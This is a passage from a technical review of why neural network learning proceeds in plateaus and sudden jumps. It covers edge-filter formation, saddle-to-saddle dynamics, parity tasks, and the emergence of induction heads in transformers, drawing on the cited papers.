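The component in the bottom row takes about a hundred times as long as the one in the top row, but its relative width is the same. All three curves are steepest at the first step and have no plateau, although they would appear to have one on a logarithmic time axis.

To get the energy profile, we also need to know $b_i$. Chowers and Weiss assume that labels have no systematic correlation with any single component, and they found correlations close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class part of ImageNet. A finite set of images still contains small accidental correlations, whose typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$. Apart from a constant and a small remainder from the random starting weights, this gives

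$$e_i(t) \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

For the three components in the table, in the same order and arbitrary units, the profile is 2.1, 1.0 and 0.3 after 10 steps. After 100 steps it is 3.2, 6.3 and 3.0, with the peak in the middle, as in trained networks. After 10,000 steps it is 3.2, 10.0 and 31.6, so the finest pattern has the largest value. In the long run the filters respond most strongly where photographs vary least, which removes the correlation between neighbouring positions, an effect called whitening. Real networks partly whiten images. In their trained first layers, the correlation between positions ten pixels apart was around 0.2, compared with over 0.5 in the raw images.

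Chowers and Weiss then fitted the formula to ordinary nonlinear networks. They fixed the learning rate and chose the number of steps $t$ that gave the best match. The correlations were 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, a set of face photographs, compared with about 0.1 for untrained filters. This is a good match for a formula with one adjustable number. But the networks had finished training, so the match doesn't show that their profiles developed along the predicted path.

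The model also lets only the filters learn, so no other adjustable weights multiply their effect. In a real network, the gradient reaches the first layer through the weights of every later layer. Products of weights are a common cause of plateaus, so the filters could follow a different path there. The formula therefore makes it plausible that frequency content develops gradually, but does not prove it for networks in which all layers learn together.

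### Do networks need edge filters?

Chowers and Weiss tested whether networks learn these filters because the filters help with recognizing objects, and found several results that count against this explanation.

Chowers and Weiss compared networks from the common VGG family after training them from different random seeds. The energy profiles had a correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, although their correlation with the untrained filters was close to zero. The profile is therefore stable in one of the four senses, because it recurs reliably across seeds. It also barely depended on the labels. When they assigned labels at random, so that the network could only memorize, the profile still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the one learned from true labels. Random labels don't define real classes that a filter could help recognize, so usefulness for recognition can't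 explain the profile.

Their formula predicts this because it includes the statistics of the patches but no information about the classes. It also predicts when the agreement should fail. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes according to how much of one particular component they contained, which made the labels depend on that component. The profiles for these labels no longer resembled those for random labels, and in one such test the correlation was around zero. In another experiment, they amplified one component in all the images while leaving the labels unrelated to it, and the profile changed as the formula predicts.

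The most direct test was to freeze the first layer at its random starting values and train the layers above it. In deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this barely changed the training or validation loss or accuracy, but it hurt shallower networks more. So a deep network doesn't need trained first-layer filters, at least on this task, and later layers seem to compensate.

The network may still use edges, because a later layer can compute them. A first layer of 64 random filters, applied to patches of 27 numbers, keeps practically all the information in each patch. Zeiler and Fergus's network had 96 filters for patches of 147 numbers, so random filters would have discarded some information, and freezing them might have hurt performance more. The experiment also doesn't show that removing the edge filters from a finished network would be harmless, since the later layers have adapted to them by then.

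Freezing the first layer of a deep VGG network before training begins does almost no harm. This result also weakens one possible argument from Freeze Training, that if freezing the first layer after a tenth of training does no harm, the layer had finished learning by then.

### From frequency to location

An energy profile can't distinguish localized filters from filters that cover the whole patch. In a patch of two pixels, for example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each cover one pixel. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, both cover the whole patch, but the two pairs have the same energy profile. In general, rotating a set of filters into combinations of one another leaves the profile unchanged. The formula might therefore be exactly right about frequencies without explaining why trained filters look like edges in a particular place.

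Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, studied how localized filters arise. They used a network whose neurons each receive the entire image, so the design didn't force any neuron to look at a small region. The task was to tell artificial images with short-range patterns from images with longer-range ones. To measure localization, they used the inverse participation ratio of a neuron's weights:

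$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 1/784 if the weights are spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned to classify more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its neurons became localized, and the rest developed wave-like patterns across the whole image.

The researchers then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same covariances, so each pair of pixels varied together as much as before. Sharp edges involve relations among more than two pixels. Gaussian images have no such relations beyond those implied by the pairs, so they look blurred by comparison. The network trained on the Gaussian images was only slightly less accurate, but none of its neurons became localized.

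A simplified version with one neuron helps explain why. Ingrosso and Goldt split the change in the weights into two parts. One depends only on the covariances between pairs of pixels. The other depends on products of three weights and on a statistic of four pixels at a time that is zero for Gaussian images. With the first part alone, the neuron didn't localize. The second part scales with the cube of the weights' size, so it is very weak while the weights are small.

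This suggests that localization should begin after a delay, whereas the energy-profile formula has no such delay. Ingrosso and Goldt's simulations did show one. In one experiment, a network with eight hidden neurons learned from one-dimensional inputs of 400 numbers. Its test error at first followed a theory that uses only the covariances. The error departed from the theory at about step 40,000 (time 100 in their units, which are training steps divided by input size), just as the weights began to localize.

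It is less clear how abruptly localization happens after the delay. Ingrosso and Goldt report when it starts but not how long it takes, and their curves for this experiment are averages over twenty runs, which could make a sharp rise look smoother. The inverse participation ratio can instead make a rise look sharper, because it contains fourth powers of the weights. Suppose a neuron has 100 weights, 99 of which stay at 1 while the other grows at a constant rate from 1 to 10. The growing weight has a relative width of 1.6, but the ratio has a relative width of about 0.8.

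Localized filters could also change long after they formed, sometimes suddenly. In these experiments the second layer's weights were fixed. When that layer was also trained, several neurons became localized early and later gained a wave-like component. And when Ingrosso and Goldt trained a single neuron on batches of only ten examples, its localized region drifted across the input and sometimes jumped to a new position or changed sign. Every position is equally good in images of this kind, so random variation between batches can move the region without making the network worse.

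### How a small advantage becomes a localized filter

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out the process for a single neuron on the same kind of task. Early in training, its weights approximately obey

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w \cdot \Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w$$

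where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the pixels in the short-range and long-range images. If every pixel has a variance of 1, each entry inside the bracket is the correlation between one pixel and the neuron's weighted sum in the long-range images. It is large where the neuron already has large weights in the neighbourhood of that pixel.

The function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. It is nearly a straight line for small correlations, and its shape for larger ones depends on the images. If it rises faster than that line, neighbourhoods with larger weights grow faster than the rest, while the second term limits the overall size of the weights. A small random advantage in one place can then become a single localized bump. If $\varphi$ rises more slowly than the line, it slows the growth of the larger weights, and the neuron learns a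 wave or a flat pattern instead.

Whether the neuron becomes localized depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, a measure of how common extreme values are. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, −2 for pixels that are always either 1 or −1, and positive when most values are small and a few are very large. Lufkin and colleagues found that localization requires a sufficiently negative excess kurtosis. They trained the neuron from 30 random starts at each of a range of excess kurtosis values, and the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. In a separate test on images with an excess kurtosis of −2, the equation predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs.

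This makes Ingrosso and Goldt's explanation more specific, because non-Gaussian images aren't always enough. One non-Gaussian dataset with frequent extreme values produced a wave, as the theory of Lufkin and colleagues predicted.

The equation also gives a reason to expect a delay. Random starting weights are spread over many pixels, so the neuron's correlation with any one pixel is small, and $\varphi$ is nearly linear until the correlation with some neighbourhood grows larger than the rest. The timing is uncertain here too, because Lufkin and colleagues show the weights at successive moments but don't report how long the change takes.

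Their model doesn't produce orientation selectivity, as they acknowledge. The neuron learns which part of the image to respond to, but not which angle, and a filter with no preferred angle isn't an edge detector in the usual sense. They suggest that adding noise might produce this selectivity, since an earlier theory of vision links noise to orientation. Testing for the same pattern in a real network would take fairly little compute. It would involve saving the first-layer weights every few steps during the first epoch and tracking each filter's frequency content, localization and orientation separately.

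## Why does gradient descent produce plateaus and jumps?

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so on a plateau the slopes must be small. The energy-profile formula for first-layer filters has no plateau because only one set of weights learns. When two sets of weights learn together and multiply each other's effects, a plateau can appear even if the task is to fit a single number.

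### One weight, then two

Take a network that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight $w$, when the correct output is $s$ times the input. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-w)^2$. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, in which weights change continuously:

$$\tau\frac{dw}{dt} = s - w$$

Here $\tau$ is a time constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Starting from zero, the weight follows $w = s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. As in the toy network with the loss $(w-3)^2$, the weight moves fastest at the start and has no plateau.

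Now suppose the network multiplies the input by $a$ and then by $b$. It can compute exactly the same functions as before, but the gradients are different:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

Each weight's speed now depends on the other's size. If both start at 0.001, each initially grows at about a thousandth of the single weight's speed. As they grow, they speed each other up, until $ab$ approaches $s$ and the bracket shrinks. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dynamical feedback principle and argues that it explains several puzzling features of neural network training.

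Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. With $s = \tau = 1$, the times are as follows.

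| Network | Starting value | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time from 10% to 90% | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Product of two | 0.001 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| Product of two | 0.000001 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.32 |

The rise takes 2.2 units of time in every row. The product of two weights looks more sudden only because the plateau before its rise is longer. Making the product's starting value a thousand times smaller lengthens that plateau by about 3.5 units without changing how long the rise takes.

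The wait grows only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks, so two layers don't easily produce a very sharp transition. To get a relative width of 0.05, $u$ would have to start near $10^{-38}$. Transitions that sharp probably need another explanation, or more layers.

If both weights start at exactly zero, both gradients are zero and neither weight ever changes. This point isn't a minimum, because raising both weights slightly lowers the loss. Raising one and lowering the other increases it. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still be lowered in some directions is called a saddle. Training that starts near a saddle is slow until the weights have moved away from it.

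### More layers, longer waits

With three small weights, the gradient of each depends on the product of the other two, so it is even smaller at the start. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how this affects the wait. In a chain where $r$ weights start at the same small value $\varepsilon$ and the rest are of ordinary size, each small weight initially grows as

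$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \kappa\,\Gamma\, w^{r-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is the product of the ordinary-sized weights and $\Gamma$ is the correlation between input and target. If $\kappa\Gamma = 1$, a small weight takes this long to reach 0.1:

| Small layers | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

In this example, making the initial weights ten times smaller doubles the wait before the output rises if there are two small layers, and makes it about a hundred times as long if there are four. The rise itself hardly changes. If a network's output is a product of three weights that all start at 0.01 and the target is 1, the output reaches half its final value after about 99 units of time and takes about 2.0 units to go from 10% to 90%. The relative width, which is the rise time divided by the time to reach half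 the final value, is therefore 0.02, compared with 0.48 for a product of two weights that start at 0.01.

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same scaling holds in wide networks with smooth nonlinear rules. They also simulated networks with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they set a constant using one starting size, and the formula then closely predicted the waits at other starting sizes.

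The length of the wait depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. Adding layers with ordinary-sized weights changes the wait only by a constant factor. Saxe and colleagues had found a related result for linear networks, which have no nonlinear rule between layers. With certain carefully chosen starting weights, a deep linear network takes longer to learn than a shallow one, but the extra time stays below a fixed limit however many layers it has.

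### How several jumps make a staircase

A real task requires a network to learn more than one number. For a linear network with two layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated. If the starting weights are suitable, the modes don't affect one another during training, and each follows the equation for the product of two weights with its own value of $s$.

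Stronger modes grow sooner and faster. Suppose there are three, with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each starts at 0.000001.

| Strength of mode | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Loss once it is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 0 |

The loss starts at 0.656 and falls in three steps separated by plateaus. If each mode depended on one weight instead of a product of two, all three modes would start improving immediately, and the loss would fall smoothly.

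On each plateau, the weights are near a saddle where the network has learned some modes and the others are still close to zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. Saxe and colleagues' solution approximated simulations of two networks reasonably well: a linear network that started from small random weights, and a network with a smooth nonlinear activation function called tanh.

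Nam and colleagues describe a similar model for a set of parity problems like the one Michaud and colleagues used. The more common problems act like strong modes, so the network learns them first. After the researchers set the model's free constants using the first skill, it matched the order and timing of the later jumps in a two-layer nonlinear network. This gives the quantization model a possible mechanism, since ordinary gradient descent can produce the separate steps it assumes. But Nam and colleagues' model starts with a ready-made function for each parity problem, so it explains when the network comes to rely on each function but not how the network learns it.

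A target with several parts doesn't always produce a staircase. Rawal and DeWeese showed that in their networks, which output a single number, all the features of the target contribute to one growing signal and leave the first saddle together. Networks also learn modes with similar strengths at overlapping times, so their steps merge.

### Neurons, kernels and attention heads

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this account to several kinds of network. It treats a layer as a set of interchangeable units, which are neurons in a fully connected layer, filters (called kernels in the paper) in a convolutional layer, and heads in an attention layer.

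Their argument has three steps. First, a solution found by a narrow network is also a resting point for a wider one. If we take the best solution for a network with one neuron and add a second neuron whose weights are all zero, the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero for both neurons, so the wider network is also at rest. This point is usually a saddle, because the second neuron could lower the loss with the right weights.

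Second, a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. For example, a network with a hundred neurons can follow the same path as a network with one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if zero weights give zero output.

The third step is to explain why training would come close to such a path. Zhang and colleagues found two reasons, and which one applies depends on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights. If the output is proportional to those weights, as in a linear network, every unit's weights grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode, so the units soon align with it and act like one unit.

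If the output depends on the product of two incoming weights, the unit that starts largest grows much faster than the others. The simplest version is the equation $dv/dt = v^2$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The same thing happens in linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the exponential function, because the key and query weights multiply each other. One head grows while the rest stay small, and then a second head grows.

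Each step adds something different depending on the architecture. A linear network adds one mode at a time, or several if their strengths are equal. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, each new unit adds a kink to the graph of the function. A convolutional network adds kernels, and an attention layer adds heads. Zhang and colleagues simulated six small networks of these kinds, and each plateaued at a solution that needed only one unit before reaching a solution that needed two.

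The theory makes different predictions for linear self-attention and linear networks. Adding heads should shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the random starting sizes are then closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network should make little difference. Giving all the modes the same strength should remove every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shorten them in linear self-attention. Simulations confirmed these predictions.

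These results complicate the three-row table. If a convolutional network can learn its kernels one at a time, a simple feature such as an edge detector could appear suddenly, even though it doesn't depend on other learned features.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the resting points of general networks, but the movement between those points only for two-layer networks with simple rules. They also describe an exception, a two-layer tanh network, which starts out like a linear network. Its aligned units don't stay aligned as the weights grow, so it probably doesn't move from saddle to saddle in general.

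In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. They found that along the fastest way out, the later layers each pass on approximately one pattern. The approximation improves slowly with depth. A layer has to be sixteen times as deep in the network for the guaranteed dominance of its strongest pattern to double. The first few layers can be more complicated. For one small dataset they constructed, the first layer passes on two patterns and the later layers pass on one. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the network visits a series of further saddles after leaving the first.

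### Large initial weights remove the plateau

So far, the weights have started small. Consider a network with 100 hidden neurons, each with an incoming weight of 1. Half have an outgoing weight of 1 and the other half −1, so their contributions cancel and the output starts at zero. If the target is 1, the output follows

$$\tau\frac{df}{dt} \approx 200\,(1-f)$$

The one-weight equation applies here too, but learning is faster. There is no plateau, and each weight has to change by only about 0.005, or half a percent, because many small changes add up to the required output.

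Researchers call this the lazy regime, because the network fits its target while its features hardly change. In the rich regime, the features change substantially. Bantzis and colleagues note that the loss in the lazy regime is approximately a simple bowl over the region the weights cross, which explains why training is smooth. They also note that networks in the rich regime can learn some functions that networks in the lazy regime cannot, so using large initial weights to avoid plateaus can prevent a network from learning those functions.

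Large weights in only one layer can have a similar effect. In the two-weight network, suppose $a$ starts at 3, $b$ starts at 0 and the target is 1. Training moves $a$ to about 3.02 and $b$ to about 0.33. Almost all the learning happens in $b$, which behaves like a single weight. Nam and colleagues explain that a layer with much larger weights than the other receives a negligible gradient and stays nearly fixed, so the layers no longer speed each other up.

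The transition between the rich and lazy regimes is gradual. When Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the random initial weights, the plateaus became shorter and less distinct, but at intermediate sizes the networks still learned simpler solutions before more complex ones. A network can also have a smooth loss curve without being lazy. When the researchers started a linear network from large weights that already contained the right number of patterns, though not the right ones, the loss dropped exponentially with no plateau, yet the network reached the same kind of solution as one in the rich regime.

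### When partial solutions don't help

Small weights slow down learning even if the target is easy to detect. A different kind of plateau occurs when the training signal is too weak at first. The formula for the escape from the first saddle divides by the correlation between input and target. Rawal and DeWeese require this correlation to be greater than zero, but it is zero for some targets.

Parity is the standard example. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, the parity of four bits is their product, $z_1z_2z_3z_4$. Knowing three of the bits gives no information about the product, because the fourth is equally likely to make it 1 or −1. A network that detects one, two or three of the relevant bits therefore predicts the parity no better than one that detects none.

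Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared this target with a second one that also depends on four bits:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

In a staircase function, the first bit is useful by itself, and each bit the network learns makes the next one easier to find. Suppose the relevant bits are hidden among $d$ inputs. An untrained network's gradient picks up the first bit clearly, but it picks up a four-bit product with a strength of only about $d^{-3/2}$, which is 0.001 for 100 inputs.

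Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of a target by its "leap", which is the largest number of new bits any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase function and 4 for the four-bit product. They conjecture that a target with $d$ inputs takes about $d$ training steps if its leap is 1, and about $d^{k-1}$ steps if its leap $k$ is at least 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 inputs the staircase function would take 100 steps and the product a million. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with a modified training procedure and Gaussian inputs.

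A target can also produce several plateaus of this kind. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues gave a network with 300 neurons the target

$$z_1 + z_1\cdots z_5 + z_1\cdots z_9 + z_1\cdots z_{14}$$

among 100 inputs. The test error fell in steps as the network picked up the four terms in order. The terms after the first add four, four and five new bits, and their plateaus were much longer than the wait for the first.

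Intermediate terms can also shorten a plateau. Learning the four-bit product alone takes about $d^3$ steps. Adding the term $z_1z_2$ to the target reduces this to about $d$, because the network can then learn the bits two at a time.

A network may still be changing while its loss is flat. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), research from 2022 attributed the sharp transition on parity tasks to the gradual growth of a signal that doesn't show up in the loss. The delay before filters become localized in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments seems related, since localization also depends on relations among several inputs at once.

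### Competition between two solutions

A network may already have a solution that works reasonably well when a better one becomes available. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo et al., 2024) studied this with a task in which people and networks chose between two responses to a cloud of moving, coloured dots. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the correct response. Partway through, colour began to predict it too, without any announcement. Motion was often hard to see, so using colour was the better strategy.

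The networks were very small, with one input for motion and one for colour, each multiplied by a weight and a gate. Training penalized the absolute size of the gates, which pushed unhelpful gates towards zero, and added random noise to the updates. Much as some of the 99 human participants did, some of the 99 networks switched abruptly to using colour after a delay that varied between networks, while other networks never switched.

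The penalty creates a threshold because it pulls the colour gate towards zero with a constant force, while the task pushes the gate open with a force proportional to the colour weight. If the penalty has a force of 0.1 and the task's force is half the weight, the gate stays shut while the weight is below 0.2, and the network's behaviour doesn't change. The noise can still make the weight drift. If the weight passes 0.2, the gate opens and the weight grows faster, which pushes the gate open further. Löwe and colleagues found that the sudden switches depended on both the penalized gates and the noise, which let the network build up what they call "silent knowledge" about colour before using it.

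The feedback between gate and weight is another case of two quantities multiplying each other, but here the network starts with a working solution. The penalty suppresses a better solution until the weight crosses the threshold.

### A threshold in the finished network

Competition between solutions can also produce a jump as the number of training examples increases, independent of training time. Suppose one solution makes an error on every training example, with a penalty of 1 each time, while another makes no errors but has a fixed penalty of 300 because it needs a more unusual arrangement of weights. The first solution has the lower total penalty with 299 examples, but the second does with 301. Each total is a smooth function of the number of examples, but the best solution changes abruptly.

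*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found a transition of this kind in a theory of copy heads. A copy head attends to the previous token, and is the earlier of the two heads in the circuit that contains an induction head. The theory describes a single attention layer whose task is to output the previous token at every position in a random sequence.

They used Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern a network should favour, given its training examples and the random distribution of its initial weights. They reduced the problem to two numbers, which measure how much the attention head attends to all positions equally and how much it attends to the previous position. Each pair of values has a penalty, which is lower when the pattern fits the data well and when many arrangements of weights can produce it.

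For ordinary attention, the cost function has two separate minima over part of the range of training-set sizes, one for weak copying and one for strong copying. The two are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and with more sequences the strong-copying minimum is deeper. The pattern with the lowest cost therefore changes abruptly from weak to strong copying, and the loss jumps too. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

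With linear attention, the attention layer contributed nothing when trained on 20 sequences. With 100, it attended to all tokens equally, after a transition in which this pattern grew continuously from zero, like the new resting points in the bifurcation equation $dx/dt = rx - x^3$. The copying pattern then developed gradually, rather than abruptly, as the training set grew. So the abruptness in this model depends on the exponential function in attention as well as on the task. The researchers checked the theory by sampling networks from the Bayesian distribution and by training networks with Adam, a common optimizer.

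The horizontal axis in this theory is the amount of training data, so each point on the curve describes a different network after training. The calculation doesn't determine whether a network trained on 800 sequences develops its copy head slowly or abruptly. Lavie and colleagues explicitly separate the pattern that the data favour from the question of whether an optimizer reaches it. Their result is evidence for a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but it doesn't show that the copy head appears suddenly during training.

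### Telling the causes apart

The three causes of abruptness respond to different changes in training, so experiments can separate them.

| Cause | What lengthens the wait | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Products of small weights | Smaller initial weights, more layers with small weights | Larger initial weights |
| No signal from partial solutions | More irrelevant inputs, more relevant inputs that have to be found together | Intermediate targets, or data in which parts of the solution are useful |
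| Competition with an existing solution | A stronger penalty on the better solution, too little data to favour it | A weaker penalty, more data |

The causes can also occur together. A network that learns parity from small initial weights has to deal with the first two at once.

None of these theories matches the Bau Lab's suggestion that suddenness depends on circuit complexity. The staircase function and the four-bit product both combine four bits, but the staircase takes far fewer steps to learn because each part lowers the loss before the others are in place. The theories suggest a more specific hypothesis, that a circuit tends to arrive suddenly when its parts lower the loss very little until they work together. A simple feature can also arrive late and abruptly if it depends on a product of very small weights.

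### From these theories to practical training

Most of these calculations assume very small initial weights, simple data and gradient flow. Practical networks usually start with larger weights and train in finite, noisy steps. The noise can help them escape some saddles sooner. The theories are still relevant to larger models. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier studies that found stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers when researchers varied the initial weights or a related setting.

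The optimizer may matter even more. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. In an idealized version without noise or momentum, every weight moves at the same constant speed, however small its gradient is. The product of two weights then grows as the square of time, and its rise has a relative width of about 0.9, almost regardless of how small the weights were at the start. The three modes with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would start growing together, and if each had its own pair of weights, the weakest would finish first because it has the least distance to cover. With real data, noise can make up most of the gradient's typical size, so dividing by that size amplifies a weak signal much less. Plateaus can therefore still occur under Adam, but formulas derived for gradient flow may give the wrong plateau lengths.

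Network design also affects plateaus. Normalization rescales activations to a standard size, so small weights in one layer need not weaken the signal reaching the next. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Two such layers with one weight each compute $(1+w_1)(1+w_2)x$ instead of $w_1w_2x$, so the gradient of $w_1$ is no longer close to zero when $w_2$ is small. But residual connections don't remove the products inside a layer. An attention head's query and key weights still multiply each other, as do its value and output weights, so a single head can still cause a plateau.

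## Do circuits built from several parts appear all at once?

The induction circuit needs at least two attention heads, one of which works on the output of the other, so it is a good test of the Bau Lab's claim that composed circuits form suddenly. It forms in a fairly short window of training. But being composed of several parts doesn't by itself predict whether a circuit will form suddenly, because single-layer networks also learn in jumps and some circuits that span several layers form gradually.

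### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. The circuit predicts B in three steps.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and leaves a record that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head produces a query that matches positions with the record "preceded by A". Position B has that record, so it receives most of the attention.
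3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

This works for any A and B, so the circuit isn't a stored table of common pairs. It normally requires two layers because how much a head attends to a position depends only on the vectors at that position and the current one. The vector at B's position doesn't contain information about which token came before B unless an earlier layer has added it.

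*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and make that token more likely to be predicted next. This definition allows for more than one way of wiring the circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head then attends one place after it.

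In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described how his team tested the three-step account in two-layer models. They replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row added another 10%. The account is therefore almost complete for the previous-token head but leaves out some of what the induction head does.

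### The window in which induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed while the difference was rising.

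The training loss also had a bump, a short stretch in which the curve became steeper instead of continuing to flatten. Over this stretch, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

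This change is only moderately sudden when measured by relative width. If the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens covers the middle 80% of the rise and the midpoint is at 3.75 billion, the relative width is about 0.67, close to that of a product of two weights that starts at 0.001. The change looks more abrupt on a plot of the whole training run because the window covers only 1–2% of training for the large models. A single model's transition may be narrower than this rounded range.

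The small models have enough checkpoints to show the shape of the curve. Olsson and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, which gives about 40 in a window of two billion tokens. The large models have only about 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the one before. In the large models with a constant batch size, the checkpoints around the transition fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. The large models could therefore have changed abruptly or steadily between checkpoints.

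The learning rate may be a complication. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that seemed to explain the transition, but in the small models the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window. This doesn't explain why one-layer models on the same schedule had no transition, but it could affect the timing and shape of the rise in the others.

### Which evidence is causal

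Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time, but this is a correlation. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that something else could produce both, such as a general ability of later layers to use the output of earlier layers.

One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved. This is what we'd expect if induction heads were responsible, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In the altered models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

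$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost the key of A. A head can then match this key to the second A without a previous-token head. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

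The most direct evidence comes from removing heads after training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. It also reduced in-context learning in small models that had blocks of ordinary neurons, but that result is harder to interpret because the neurons and heads interact. Olsson and colleagues didn't run these tests on their large models.

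| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Two layers or more, up to 13 billion parameters | Correlational |
| Smeared keys allow the transition or bring it forward | One and two layers | Causal |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Small models, up to six layers | Causal |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concludes that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, and treats the same claim about large models as a hypothesis. The one-layer model with smeared keys doesn't need one head to work on another's output, but it still has a transition. The dependence between layers therefore seems to delay the transition but not to be necessary for it.

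### Do the parts form before the whole?

A circuit could appear suddenly because its parts do, or because parts that have been growing slowly start to work together. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found strong evidence of slow growth in a simple setting.

They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten possible states, and each training sequence came from one of $K$ chains chosen before training. To predict an unfamiliar chain, the network has to work out from the sequence itself which states tend to follow the current one. A "statistical induction head" does this by attending to the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state and averaging the results.

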